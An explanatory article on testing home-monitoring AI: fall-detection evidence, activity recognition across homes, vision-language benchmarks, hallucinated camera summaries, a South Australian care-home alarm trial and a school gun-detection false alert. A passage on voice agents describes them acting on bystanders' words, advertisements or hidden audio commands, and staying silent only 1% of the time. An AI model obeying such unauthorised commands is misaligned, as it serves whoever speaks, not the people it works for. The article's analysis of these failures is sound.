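Ten of the 22 real-world evaluations that Broadley and colleagues reviewed, published up to March 2018, included sensors installed in the room. The review compared methods of testing and did not rank the systems, but it shows how little there was to test them on. These are some of the collections:

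| Sensor | People monitored | Falls recorded | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7 | 29 | over 21,000 hours |
| Kinect depth camera | 16 | 9 | 3,339 days |
| Kinect depth camera | 67 | 67 | 10,707 days |
| Kinect depth camera | 1 | 142 | 601 days |
| Doppler radar | 1 | 13 | 10 days |
| Doppler radar | 1 | 6 | 7 days |

The two radar collections each come from a single person who fell about once a day. Someone who falls that often may well fall differently from a woman who falls once in three years, and probably lives differently too. The largest Kinect collection is much stronger evidence because it has 67 falls over a combined 29 years of monitoring.

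Across all 22 studies, wearable and ambient, the median number of falls was 17.5. A detector that catches 14 of 17 falls has a measured sensitivity of 82%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 96%. A test of that size can distinguish two products only if their sensitivities differ greatly.

None of the 22 studies had run a live alarm using room sensors alone, though a care-home trial in South Australia later did. Analysing a recording is easier than running a live alarm, because researchers can choose which parts to analyse. One camera study had 14,000 hours of video but used only the 20 minutes before each fall.

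The false-alarm figures are also incomplete, because none of the papers on room sensors reported how much of the time the person was within range. A camera in the living room raises no false alarms while the resident is in the bathroom, but it can't detect a fall there either. If researchers divide its false alarms by 24 hours a day, the hours the resident spends out of range make the system look better.

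For unusual falls, how the researchers decided that a fall had happened may matter more than any of this. Some relied on participants' reports, some on staff, and many did not say. In the more careful studies, experts checked the sensor signal around the reported time. Broadley and colleagues warn that an expert who finds nothing resembling a fall may leave the case out, so that the test keeps falls with a familiar signal and loses the unusual ones. A slow slide off the edge of a mattress could be left out this way. Real-world tests would then overestimate how well systems detect the falls that designers did not anticipate.

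All of these recordings date from before 2019, and software for radar and video has improved a great deal since, so a current system might do much better on the same falls. Recording enough falls to prove it is still as difficult as it was then, because old people do not fall any more often.

### Moving to another home

Everyday activities are much easier to record than falls because people cook and sleep whether or not anyone is studying them. Many researchers use recordings from CASAS, a smart-home project at Washington State University. Its datasets list every sensor event in a home, such as a motion detector firing or a door opening, with labels for what the resident was doing. *LastAct* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the homes. Aruba had one resident, whose family visited regularly, Milan also had one resident, and two people shared the Kyoto7 apartment.

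The sensors have names like M01, which don't indicate their location. A model trained on data from the Aruba home may learn to label M01 followed by M02 as breakfast, but in the Milan home, M01 could be in the bathroom. The new home may also have a different number of sensors, a different floor plan and a resident who skips breakfast.

Accuracy would hide much of the damage, just as it hid the one missed collapse among 1,000 naps. The Aruba recordings contain 2,910 episodes of relaxing and only six of an activity labelled "Resperate". Researchers therefore often report macro-F1. For each activity they calculate F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

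F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each activity, giving every activity the same weight. The Aruba dataset has 11 activities, so total failure on one of them, however rare, can lower macro-F1 by up to nine points.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ a lot even when a system is trained and tested in the same home. Shi and colleagues, whose system TRACE uses a language model to revise the output of ordinary recognition software, held back three 20-day stretches of the Aruba recordings for testing. DeepCASAS, an established neural network, did best on these, with an accuracy of 88.6% but a macro-F1 of 59.4%. TRACE reached 85.9% and 52.0%, so its extra context did not help in a home with fairly regular patterns. It did substantially better than the other systems on the Milan and Kyoto7 recordings, where activities were harder to tell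 apart.

Shi and colleagues then trained the systems in one of the three homes and tested them in another, in all six combinations. The conventional systems generally lost a lot of accuracy, and TRACE performed best in every combination. When trained in Milan and tested in Aruba, for example, it was better at recognising sleeping and relaxing, which take up many hours but trigger few sensors. A system that relies on a short burst of sensor events has little information while someone is asleep, whereas the time of night and the last known activity are strong clues.

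A real move would be harder than this test in at least one respect, because the new resident might do things the software has no label for. The researchers ruled this out by converting the labels from the different homes to a common list and keeping only the activities that the homes shared. TRACE also needs a written description of the home's layout, the resident's habits, and the usual times and places of her activities. An installer could get much of that from an interview, but someone would have to update it when her routine changed, for example after a hospital stay.

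The accuracy losses of up to about 40% in studies of phone sensors may not apply to ambient sensors. A phone moves with its owner, while a motion detector's signal depends on where it is mounted. The loss could therefore be larger when a system trained in one home is used in another, or smaller if the two homes have similar layouts.

### When one activity runs into the next

Recognition software loses some accuracy even when the home stays the same. It usually analyzes the most recent stretch of sensor events, called a window. In many benchmarks, researchers cut the recordings so that each window starts when an activity starts and contains only that activity. A live system doesn't know when an activity begins, so its window often contains the end of one activity and the start of the next. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of window "pure" and the second "cross", though both come from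 the same home.

To find out how common pure windows are, the researchers slid a 100-event window along the last fifth of the recorded days, one event at a time. Only about 44% of the windows in Aruba and Milan were pure, so the usual kind of test leaves out more than half of the windows a live system in those homes would have to interpret.

Their own system, LastAct, deals with this in several steps. It plots the sensor events on the floor plan as a series of small images, so that a walk from bedroom to kitchen appears as a trail. One component decides whether the window contains a change of activity. If it does, another estimates where the last change occurred, and the classifier gives almost no weight to anything before that point. Liu and colleagues trained this system's classifier and five earlier ones on pure windows and tested them all on the sliding ones. (Orange is a fourth home,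 from outside CASAS, with more varied sensors.)

| Home | Best earlier method, macro-F1 | LastAct, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aruba | 38.6% | 44.6% |
| Milan | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Kyoto7 | 42.5% | 48.6% |
| Orange | 63.1% | 72.9% |

LastAct scored higher in every home, although the standard deviation of its Kyoto7 results over three runs was 8.5 points, more than its lead there. But even the best available system had a macro-F1 below 50% in three of the four homes, despite being tested in the same home where it was trained.

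DeepCASAS was the best earlier method in Aruba, at 38.6%. In the test by Shi and colleagues, a version of DeepCASAS reached 59.4% in the same home. The two teams used different versions, lists of activities, window lengths and scoring methods, so the 21-point difference can't be attributed to any single cause. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, and the choice would greatly change a buyer's idea of the product.

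Mixed windows matter most when something happens suddenly. Suppose a woman feels faint while cooking and sits down on the hall floor. Cooking sets off sensors constantly and sitting still sets off hardly any, so a window of the last 100 events may hold 95 from the kitchen and five from the hall. Until she moves, no new events push out the old ones, and software that goes by the majority of events would report that she is still cooking. LastAct's approach should help if it detects the change, but it would have only five events to go on when working out what she is doing.

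### Describing sensors in words

There is good evidence that software can recover some of the accuracy lost between homes. TDOST, a method Thukral and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces sensor names like M01 with short descriptions, such as a sentence saying that the motion sensor in the kitchen has detected movement. A language model already trained on large amounts of text turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. A second network learns which sequences of these lists correspond to which activities.

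Because "kitchen" means much the same in every home, what the network learns in one home can apply in another. Thukral and colleagues reported accuracy and F1 scores above 70% in some homes that were not in the model's training data. That is a considerable achievement, since a model that depends on sensor codes can transfer almost nothing it learns to a new home. With this approach, a supplier would not have to collect and label weeks of recordings in each customer's home. Shi and colleagues use the same technique to produce TRACE's first guesses.

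TDOST handles changes in the names, number and arrangement of sensors, as long as the rooms serve the same purposes and someone describes each sensor correctly. The quality of the descriptions seems to matter a great deal. In the sliding-window test by Liu and colleagues, TDOST was the best of the earlier methods in Orange, where sensors have informative names such as "kitchen_oven_power". In Aruba, where sensors have generic codes, it scored 36.5% and was one of the weakest. Part of the difference may be because Orange also had many long activities, and therefore more pure windows.

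Making the method portable may also reduce its accuracy somewhat. When Shi and colleagues trained and tested TDOST within Aruba, its macro-F1 was 51.7%, about eight points below that of DeepCASAS. A supplier with plenty of labelled recordings from one building might do better with a model that learns that building's peculiarities, though moving the sensors could remove that advantage.

Windows that contain more than one activity remain a problem for TDOST. Liu and colleagues also ran a test that deliberately included many changes of activity. In Orange, lengthening the window from 40 to 100 events lowered TDOST's macro-F1 from 55.7% to 50.7%, while LastAct's rose from 55.0% to 61.7%. TDOST turns the whole window into text, including events from the resident's previous activity, and has no way to exclude them.

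Better descriptions don't help when they are out of date or the same event has come to mean something else. If a cleaner knocks the kitchen sensor off the wall and puts it back up in the hall, the software will keep receiving sentences about the kitchen. If a resident starts eating her meals in bed, an accurate account of the bedroom sensor will still suggest that she is resting. A sentence about the kettle also can't show whether the mother or the home help switched it on.

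## Do vision-language models cope better with situations nobody planned for?

TDOST draws on a language model's knowledge of what a kitchen is, but it still picks an activity from a fixed list. A vision-language model can do without the list because it takes video frames and a question in ordinary words, and writes an answer. If the resident has a seizure in her armchair, the model can describe it as a seizure even though nobody at the camera company thought to include seizures.

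There is a strong case for hoping that these models cope better. They learn from very large collections of pictures and text, which cover far more kinds of scene than a dataset of 500 staged falls on a crash mat. They can also give reasons for an interpretation, which a classifier that outputs only softmax scores can't do. Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* presents the change to these models as a move beyond cameras that recognise "a narrow set of specific things", such as motion, people and packages.

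Google now sells such a service, Gemini for Home, which entered early access in October 2025. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a camera that used to report "activity or animal detected" can now report a dog barking and digging in the garden. The service also sends a summary called Home Brief every evening and lets users search past events by typing a question.

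Since May 27, 2026, an event the owner describes can also start any routine in the home. Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026) gives the example of floodlights that come on when a raccoon pokes around the bins. In an announcement included in Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, Google promises that "anything your camera can see" can be a trigger. The owner writes both the label and the rule in a single sentence. For most such sentences, nobody will have measured how reliably the model recognises the event.

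### What counts as unusual?

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can pick out unusual events in home-camera footage. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the camera maker Wyze, collected 1,203 videos, mostly from YouTube. The videos fall into seven categories: security, wildlife, pets, babies, children, older people and everything else. Annotators marked each video as normal, abnormal or, if they could not agree, "vague abnormal", which was scored as abnormal.

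In the annotators' guidelines, the abnormal events in the category for older people are falls, signs of distress and abuse, which few would dispute. Other choices are debatable. Raccoons count as dangerous wildlife, and a pet left outside alone for a long time counts as abnormal. A model that mistook a cat left outside this way for a raccoon would still be marked correct.

The researchers prompted six models from 2024 in several ways. The simplest prompt asked only whether the video contained an anomaly. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave three worked examples in words or included the full guidelines. The most elaborate method chained three requests. The first told the model to condense the guidelines into a short list of rules, the second asked for a description and a verdict, and the third told the model to check the verdict against the rules.

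| Model | Accuracy, simple prompt | Sensitivity, simple prompt | Accuracy, chain | Sensitivity, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.4% | 31.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.4% | 25.7% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 55.2% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.9% | 63.8% | 70.8% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8% | 81.4% | 79.1% | 82.1% |

With the simple prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed about three anomalies in four. The sixth model, VILA-13b, labeled every video normal, which gave it 46% accuracy because 46% of the videos were normal. The chain raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points across the five models in the table. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the chain beat every other prompting method in five of the seven categories.

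Part of that gain comes from giving the model the same rules the annotators had. In one example, a model judged a cat alone outdoors to be normal, but the third request changed its answer because one of the rules covers unaccompanied pets. Many cat owners would agree with the first answer. A household could usefully write its own rules, but someone would then have to list in advance what matters, and much of the appeal of these models was avoiding that.

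The wording of the question also had a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether a video was normal instead of whether it was abnormal, its accuracy rose from 57% to 74%. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same change in wording lowered its accuracy from 74% to 62%. An owner who types a trigger into an app cannot know which wording will work better.

Ambiguous videos were the hardest. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged only 16% of the 91 "vague abnormal" videos with the simple prompt and 56% with the chain. GPT-4o mini flagged 81%, but a model that flagged every video would score 100% on this set, and with the chain GPT-4o mini flagged normal videos more often than the other four models did.

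Some of the errors came from missing context. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a dog engaging with a person. The dog could be playing with its owner or trying to drive off an intruder. The model can describe the movements perfectly and still have no information about whether the person lives there.

### Judging a home from its device log

In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of judgement without pictures. They gave language models the recorded states of household devices, such as locks, heaters and humidity sensors, and asked whether anything was wrong. Some problems are visible in a single snapshot, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Others appear only over time, such as a tap left running or a humidifier that is on while the air gets drier.

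Half of the 4,400 samples contained an anomaly, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.1% on the snapshots. It did only slightly better than guessing on the problems that depend on context, scoring 57.8% according to the abstract, or 59.5% going by the error rates in the results table.

Claude was not the best of the 13 models tested. On snapshots, GPT-5 detected 68.9% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the normal samples, which gives an accuracy of about 82%. On the context-dependent problems, it detected 48.8% and wrongly flagged 22.2%, which gives about 63%.

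The top F1 score on those harder problems was 67.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that flags every sample would score 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% sensitivity. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing this, since it flagged 78% of the normal samples.

The models' explanations were no more dependable than their verdicts. Zou and colleagues had another language model score the explanations against correct ones for 100 anomalies of each type. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the snapshots, explaining 74% of them acceptably. On the context-dependent anomalies, the best model averaged 3.19 out of 5, below the 4 required for an acceptable explanation.

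GPT-5 wrote some of the benchmark's normal samples, and the researchers made the anomalies by editing normal samples, so a real broken humidifier might be easier or harder to detect. Including worked examples in the prompt raised the average F1 by 9.8 points on snapshots and 7.5 on context-dependent problems, though that comparison used only 50 samples of each type.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

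Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in the two benchmarks, and nobody seems to have published results on either for models released since mid-2026. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), a newer test on similar footage, tested 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 real home-camera clips. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The team also works at Wyze, and the clips come from the company's user forum, where people tend to post things that surprised them.

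| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice what changed | 92.4% | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Recommend a response | 89.5% | 86.5% | 55.0% |
| Infer intent | 87.2% | 84.5% | 51.3% |
| Recognise the subject | 78.5% | 72.8% | 52.8% |
| Count | 66.1% | 61.6% | 33.1% |
| Put events in order | 65.7% | 56.8% | 38.1% |
| All ten tasks | 81.2% | 76.6% | 53.5% |

Vision-language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. They have improved most at working out what somebody is trying to do and how the homeowner should respond, where earlier models were thought to be weakest. The conclusion from the 2024 results that these models can't interpret a home scene is out of date.

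Vision-language models are still weak at counting and at working out the order of events. If Gemini 4 Argon guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the order, it succeeded in working it out in only about 54% of the questions. Order often determines what an event means. A carer who enters a room and finds a woman on the floor has done nothing wrong, but one who enters and leaves her on the floor may have.

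The test may understate what the models can do, because Wang and colleagues set each model to its minimum level of reasoning and showed it one frame per second, at reduced resolution. A fall can be over between two such frames. In another respect, the test is easier than monitoring a home, because each question points the model to the event that matters and includes the right answer among the options, while a home camera system has to notice the event unprompted. Only 8% of the questions concern indoor footage. GPT-6 Astra, unlike GPT-4o in the same table, helped to draft the questions, although people then checked the facts against the video.

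*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested whether household robots could recognise unsafe actions on video. It found that the best-performing models often overreacted and warned too early, and that a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, outperformed GPT-5.1. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026), which studies fall detection at unfamiliar sites, points out that a model's scores can separate falls from other events reasonably well and still produce many false detections at the chosen threshold. Choosing a good threshold takes recordings from the site, so the installer still has to collect some even with a general model. Suppliers also replace these models often, so a published score may soon describe a model that is no longer in use.

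### Raccoons in Australia

The best-known complaints about Gemini for Home concern animals. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* describes an Australian user whose cameras kept identifying cats as raccoons, and kangaroos and wallabies as people. The user had set the location to Australia, where raccoons do not live in the wild, and had turned on personalisation.

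This looks like geographic shift, a change of place that alters how often each animal appears. Correcting for prior probability shift would be unusually simple for the cat, because the probability of a raccoon should drop to zero however much the cat looks like one. Mistaking kangaroos for people is harder to fix, because people do live in Australia. The system already had the word "kangaroo", since it identified some kangaroos correctly.

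This complaint comes from one user, and geography may not fully explain it. Android Authority also quotes a user who gets "a lot of raccoon notifications that are pretty obviously cats", without mentioning Australia. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Gemini for Home's descriptions. The closest evidence is the recognition task in *OpenHome*, where Gemini 4 Argon chose the wrong option in about one question in five, but Google's service may use a different model. Since May 2026, such a mistake can switch on the floodlights as well as produce a wrong notification.

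### Fluent descriptions of things that did not happen

When a vision-language model makes a mistake, it can produce a wrong paragraph that includes a time, a car and a person's name, whereas a conventional detector produces only a wrong label. Android Authority reports that one user's Home Brief described activity in a house that had been empty for 24 hours, and that another user's indoor camera mistook the headlights of a passing car for a person moving about the room. In a third case it reports, the system attributed a user's own movements to somebody called Michael, a name he said he had never entered.

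These errors can occur because a model produces its description one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the picture, the text so far and what usually follows such text. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that models can rely on these language patterns when the picture contains too little information. Suppose a bedroom camera picks up a heap of bedclothes in the dark, and the woman is on the floor behind the bed. The model might write "A woman is asleep in bed" because that is a likely sentence about a dark bedroom. Once it has written "asleep", it is also more likely to add that she is resting peacefully, though no camera has detected her breathing.

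Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models about images without supplying any. The models still described the missing images in detail, including signs of disease in medical scans. One model got the top score on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays without seeing any X-rays. Scores fell markedly when Asadi told the models to guess without an image.

The chest X-ray result partly reflects a flaw in the test, whose questions evidently gave away many of the answers. It doesn't prove that a model with a working camera ignores the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates when an image is present. To limit guessable questions in *OpenHome*, Wang and colleagues gave every question to three models without the video and discarded any that all three still answered correctly after two rewrites. A question that only two of the models could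 guess would have stayed in.

False descriptions seem to be common, at least in older models. Zhao and colleagues found at least one mismatch with the human account in over 1,000 of the descriptions by their three best models. Many of those mismatches may have been small, since the descriptions were up to 200 words long and GPT-4 compared them with the human accounts. But small details matter when people use descriptions instead of the recording. Google tells users they don't need to open every event to find out what happened. If the description of a fall mentions only a woman resting beside her bed, a search for falls may not find it.

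### Hearing correctly and deciding correctly

An accurate description can still lead to the wrong action. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) argues this about voice agents, which carry out spoken commands. If a television advertisement says "Order more milk", an agent can transcribe the words perfectly, choose the right shopping tool and place an order nobody wanted. The paper describes six kinds of failure, ranging from acting on a bystander's words to obeying a command hidden in the audio.

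A model can be much better at choosing the right tool than at recognizing when to stay silent. Latif and colleagues cite an experiment in which an audio model chose the correct tool in 96–97% of ordinary cases. When the same command came from a different speaker and the model should have stayed silent, it did so in only 1% of cases. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a preprint.

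Their decision rule compares acting at once with asking the user first. Let p be the probability that the action is what an authorised person wants. A correct action gains G, a wrong one costs C, and asking costs the user a little effort, κ, but always leads to the right action. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average and asking is worth G − κ, so the agent should act without asking only if

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

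With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, an easily reversed action with C = 1 requires p to be at least 0.85, and an action with C = 10 requires 0.97. Here p is the probability that the words were meant for the agent, the speaker had the authority to give the command, and the agent heard it correctly. If these three conditions are independent and each is 95% likely, p is only about 0.86, which is just enough for the first action but far too low for the second. Perfect hearing would raise p only to 0.90.

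Latif and colleagues therefore put a separate component between the model and its actions to decide whether the agent should act, wait, ask or stay silent. On recorded audio, this cut the share of overheard conversation that the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%. The agent still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming its questions were answered successfully.

A model watching through a camera can correctly report that a woman is lying on her bedroom floor, but whether to phone her daughter depends on the physiotherapist's instructions and on what the woman wants. *OpenHome* offers only limited evidence that models can make that decision. Gemini 4 Argon was much better at recommending a response than at counting, but it was choosing the best of four responses to an event in a question, which is easier than deciding, unprompted, whether an event at three in the morning justifies a phone call.

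A fall alarm is different because staying silent may be worse than acting wrongly. An extended version of the rule accounts for unanswered questions. When a question goes unanswered, the agent stays silent and incurs a penalty of M if the request was genuine. If half the questions go unanswered and M and C are both 10, the threshold drops from 0.97 to 0.47. The rule was designed for spoken requests, so these numbers shouldn't be used to set a fall alarm, but they show how much the threshold depends on whether anyone can answer.

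Asking also conflicts with the aim of demanding no attention. Playing "Are you all right?" over a loudspeaker can wake a sleeping woman, and if she doesn't answer, she may be unconscious or may have taken out her hearing aids for the night.

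## Why do alarms for rare events fail in practice?

When nobody answers the loudspeaker, someone has to go and check. How many of those trips are wasted depends on both the detector's accuracy and how rarely people fall.

Take a resident who falls twice a year. Her detector has a sensitivity of 95% and raises one false alarm a week, which is far better than the belt-worn detectors managed on real falls. Over a year it will produce about 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alerts and 52 false ones:

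precision = 1.9 / (1.9 + 52) = 3.5%

Her daughter, whose phone rings each time, will find her on the floor about once in 28 calls.

Detecting more falls would hardly change this. Even at 100% sensitivity, precision would be 2/54, or 3.7%. For half the calls to be real, false alarms would have to drop from 52 a year to about two.

This detector has a specificity of 99.99%. If it makes one decision a minute, it makes 525,600 a year and raises only 52 false alarms, or one a week. A rival product with a specificity of 99.9% sounds almost as good but would raise ten a week.

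Precision also depends on how often the resident falls. For people who fell about once a day, as in the radar recordings, the same detector would produce 347 true alerts a year and the same 52 false ones, a precision of 87%. A supplier who tested it on such a person could honestly report that figure, but the daughter could not use it to predict what share of the alerts on her own phone would be real.

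### The price of a lower threshold

The detector can still be worth using at a precision of 3.5%. If each check takes five minutes, finding one fall takes a little under two and a half hours of checking, and plenty of families would accept that. It is harder to accept in a care home, where forty residents with the same detector would generate about six alerts a day, with a real fall among them roughly every five days. Each wasted visit also takes a carer away from another resident.

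Designers who worry about misses can lower the score at which the system raises an alarm. Say this increases the sensitivity from 95% to 99% and the false alarms from one a week to five. The detector now catches more falls, but an alert does no good unless someone responds to it. If s is the sensitivity and a is the share of alerts that people answer, the share of falls that bring help is

s × a

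If staff answer every alert, the lower threshold raises the share of real events they respond to from 95% to 99%. But people tend to stop responding after many false alarms, which is called alarm fatigue. If the extra alarms lead staff to leave one alert in 20 unanswered, the share is 94%, slightly lower than before the change. If they leave one in five unanswered, it is 79%.

The formula assumes that people ignore real and false alerts equally often. Experienced carers may do better, because they know which resident always shouts at bath time. Still, choosing a good threshold requires some idea of how *a* falls as alarms increase. A laboratory test can't measure this, because nobody there has to leave another patient to respond.

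### Twelve thousand alerts in two care homes

Staff at two sites in South Australia worked with such an alarm for a year. SA Health, the state's health department, ran the trial at Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and at the aged-care service of Mount Pleasant District Hospital. Answering a question in parliament about elder abuse, the health minister described the trial as an Australian first. According to the Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2021), the trial started at Mount Pleasant on March 22, 2021, and at Northgate House a week later. SA Health hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate it.

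According to Alalouff's article in the security trade publication IFSEC Insider about PwC's evaluation, the supplier installed cameras and audio recorders in common areas, and in the bedrooms of residents who agreed. When the software detected a movement or sound it was programmed to recognise, operators at an off-site monitoring centre received a text message and contacted the care staff. The operators did not view any footage, so they could not filter out false alerts, and staff in the building had to deal with every alert passed on to them.

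The trial began with four months of calibration. The Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, a government reply to a member's question, says that delays in preparing the technology shortened the period of active use. After the calibration, technicians continued to make adjustments. They turned down the microphones because the homes were noisy, added cameras to cover blind spots, and patched the software to help it tell a person from a coat draped over a chair. The supplier also came in to act out movements to train the system, so it too learned partly from staged events.

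SA Health and the two homes expected up to 10 false alerts a day but got about three times as many, more than 12,000 over the year, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. PwC attributed "a high percentage" of them to staff who crouched to help a resident move. A carer who kneels beside a chair drops quickly and stays low, much like someone who falls.

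Care home staff crouch far more often than residents fall. If the staff of a home crouch 200 times a day and one resident falls each week, there are 1,400 crouches for every fall. Software that misreads 2% of those crouches as falls will produce 28 false alerts per fall. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is real in any care home. Developers who test a detector on equal numbers of falls and crouches would not see the problem.

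In the first months, the alerts overwhelmed staff at both sites. Crikey (2022) reports that staff paused the alerts 18 times, and during each pause the system's sensitivity was effectively zero. By the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert. At least once, the software detected a resident's fall and nobody responded.

That missed response came even though the software's accuracy, according to PwC, improved over the year. Chris Picton, who was health minister by then, compared the trial to the boy who cried wolf, which implies that the staff had stopped believing the alerts. PwC's wording, that they were "no longer able to respond", suggests that they had run out of time. These problems need different fixes, because hiring more staff would help with the workload but would not restore trust in the alerts.

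Accounts of how many real events the system detected are hard to reconcile. Crikey reported that the system accurately detected real falls and calls for help. Alalouff says that it detected less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021, and 22% between January and March 2022. If Alalouff's figures are right, the homes received large numbers of false alerts while the system missed nearly four in five real events, even in the later period. Lowering the threshold to catch more of those events would have produced even more false alerts.

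A few of the 12,000 alerts may have been real. InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) records that Picton told reporters there had been no safety risk on any of these occasions, but the government more cautiously told parliament that the alerts "were not verified as 'true events'". That wording also covers any alert that nobody had time to check.

PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia Oct 2022* (2022) cites the same evaluation as a sign that surveillance may disrupt care. That seems stronger than PwC's conclusion, but it fits the staff's complaints. Seventy percent of staff said the trial had not improved their ability to respond to safety events. Residents were mostly unbothered, and some found the extra visits comforting.

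PwC did not assess the technology itself and suggested that the trial may have allowed too little time to adapt the system to aged care. A system built in 2026 might well recognise a crouching nurse, but its buyers would still need to find out which other harmless movement, repeated hundreds of times a day, sets off false alarms instead. The trial cost A$839,564 against a budget of A$785,000, and the equipment stayed in both buildings afterwards but was switched off.

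### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

A false alert in those care homes usually meant an unnecessary walk down the corridor. On October 20, 2025, a false alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, led armed police to handcuff four teenagers.

The county's schools use Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from existing security cameras for visible firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff review any alert above a set threshold before it goes to the school. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025).

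Taki Allen, then 16, was eating Doritos outside the school with three friends while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The times below come from the district, except the 7:21 dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the students' legal complaint.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
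| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun. The officials responsible for checking the alert had assessed it correctly 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

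According to The Baltimore Banner's account of a November 2025 report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. The investigators noted that someone zooming in like this on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

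WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the complaint's harsher claim that the principal overrode the cancellation. She could have done so only if she knew about it, so the two accounts disagree about what she had seen.

People also dropped the doubt about the alert as they passed it on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, the principal wrote to the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes after she contacted him, an officer arrived expecting an armed person. Each person in the chain passed on a shorter message than they had received, just as a fall detector reduces a radar echo to a label in steps.

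According to the complaint, the original alert had a confidence rating of 90%. A reader would naturally take this to mean that nine in ten pictures with that rating show a gun. That reading is hard to reconcile with the county's record, unless nearly all its other alerts had much lower ratings.

### What the inspector general counted

The district says it has more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general's report lists 9,500. The cameras have generated thousands of alerts since 2023, and according to the Banner, fewer than 1% of these required staff to notify the police.

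Several later reports present this figure as a measure of errors. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the lawsuit cites the inspector general for a figure of more than 99% "false positives", and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* gives a similar figure. But an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police, for example if the object is a realistic toy or the pistol on a school officer's belt. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, counts fake guns among the more than 1,000 guns it says it has identified. The Banner's figure therefore sets an upper bound on how often the alerts led to police action, but does not measure how often the software was wrong.

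The software could judge images accurately and still produce a very high share of false alerts. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If he is right, that averages about one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras, and one every two weeks for each of the district's 165 schools. Few people would complain about a single camera that gave one false alert every two years, but the county has thousands of cameras, and students hardly ever carry a visible gun past one.

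Omnilert and the inspector general gave different explanations for the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson said lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. According to the inspector general's report, the system reacted to how the student moved, placed and angled his hand, and did not detect the bag as a threat. Investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near the hip or pocket. Allen, after seeing the picture, said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student’s Bag of Chips for Weapon*.

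The two explanations call for different fixes. If glare on foil caused the error, better cameras or more training pictures of shiny packaging might prevent it. But a model that relies on how a hand is held could make the same mistake when the person is holding a phone, a wallet or nothing. The New Republic notes that Omnilert has advertised its software as able to distinguish guns from phones and hand tools. Listing such objects is little help if the model is responding to the hand.

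The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias", reasoning that it looks at a moving object and does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather was not persuaded and questioned both how well the technology works on dark-skinned people and whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students. Software that does not consider race can still make more errors with some groups than others. Answering his question about the technology would require a count of false alerts by group, and the Banner's account of the report does not mention one.

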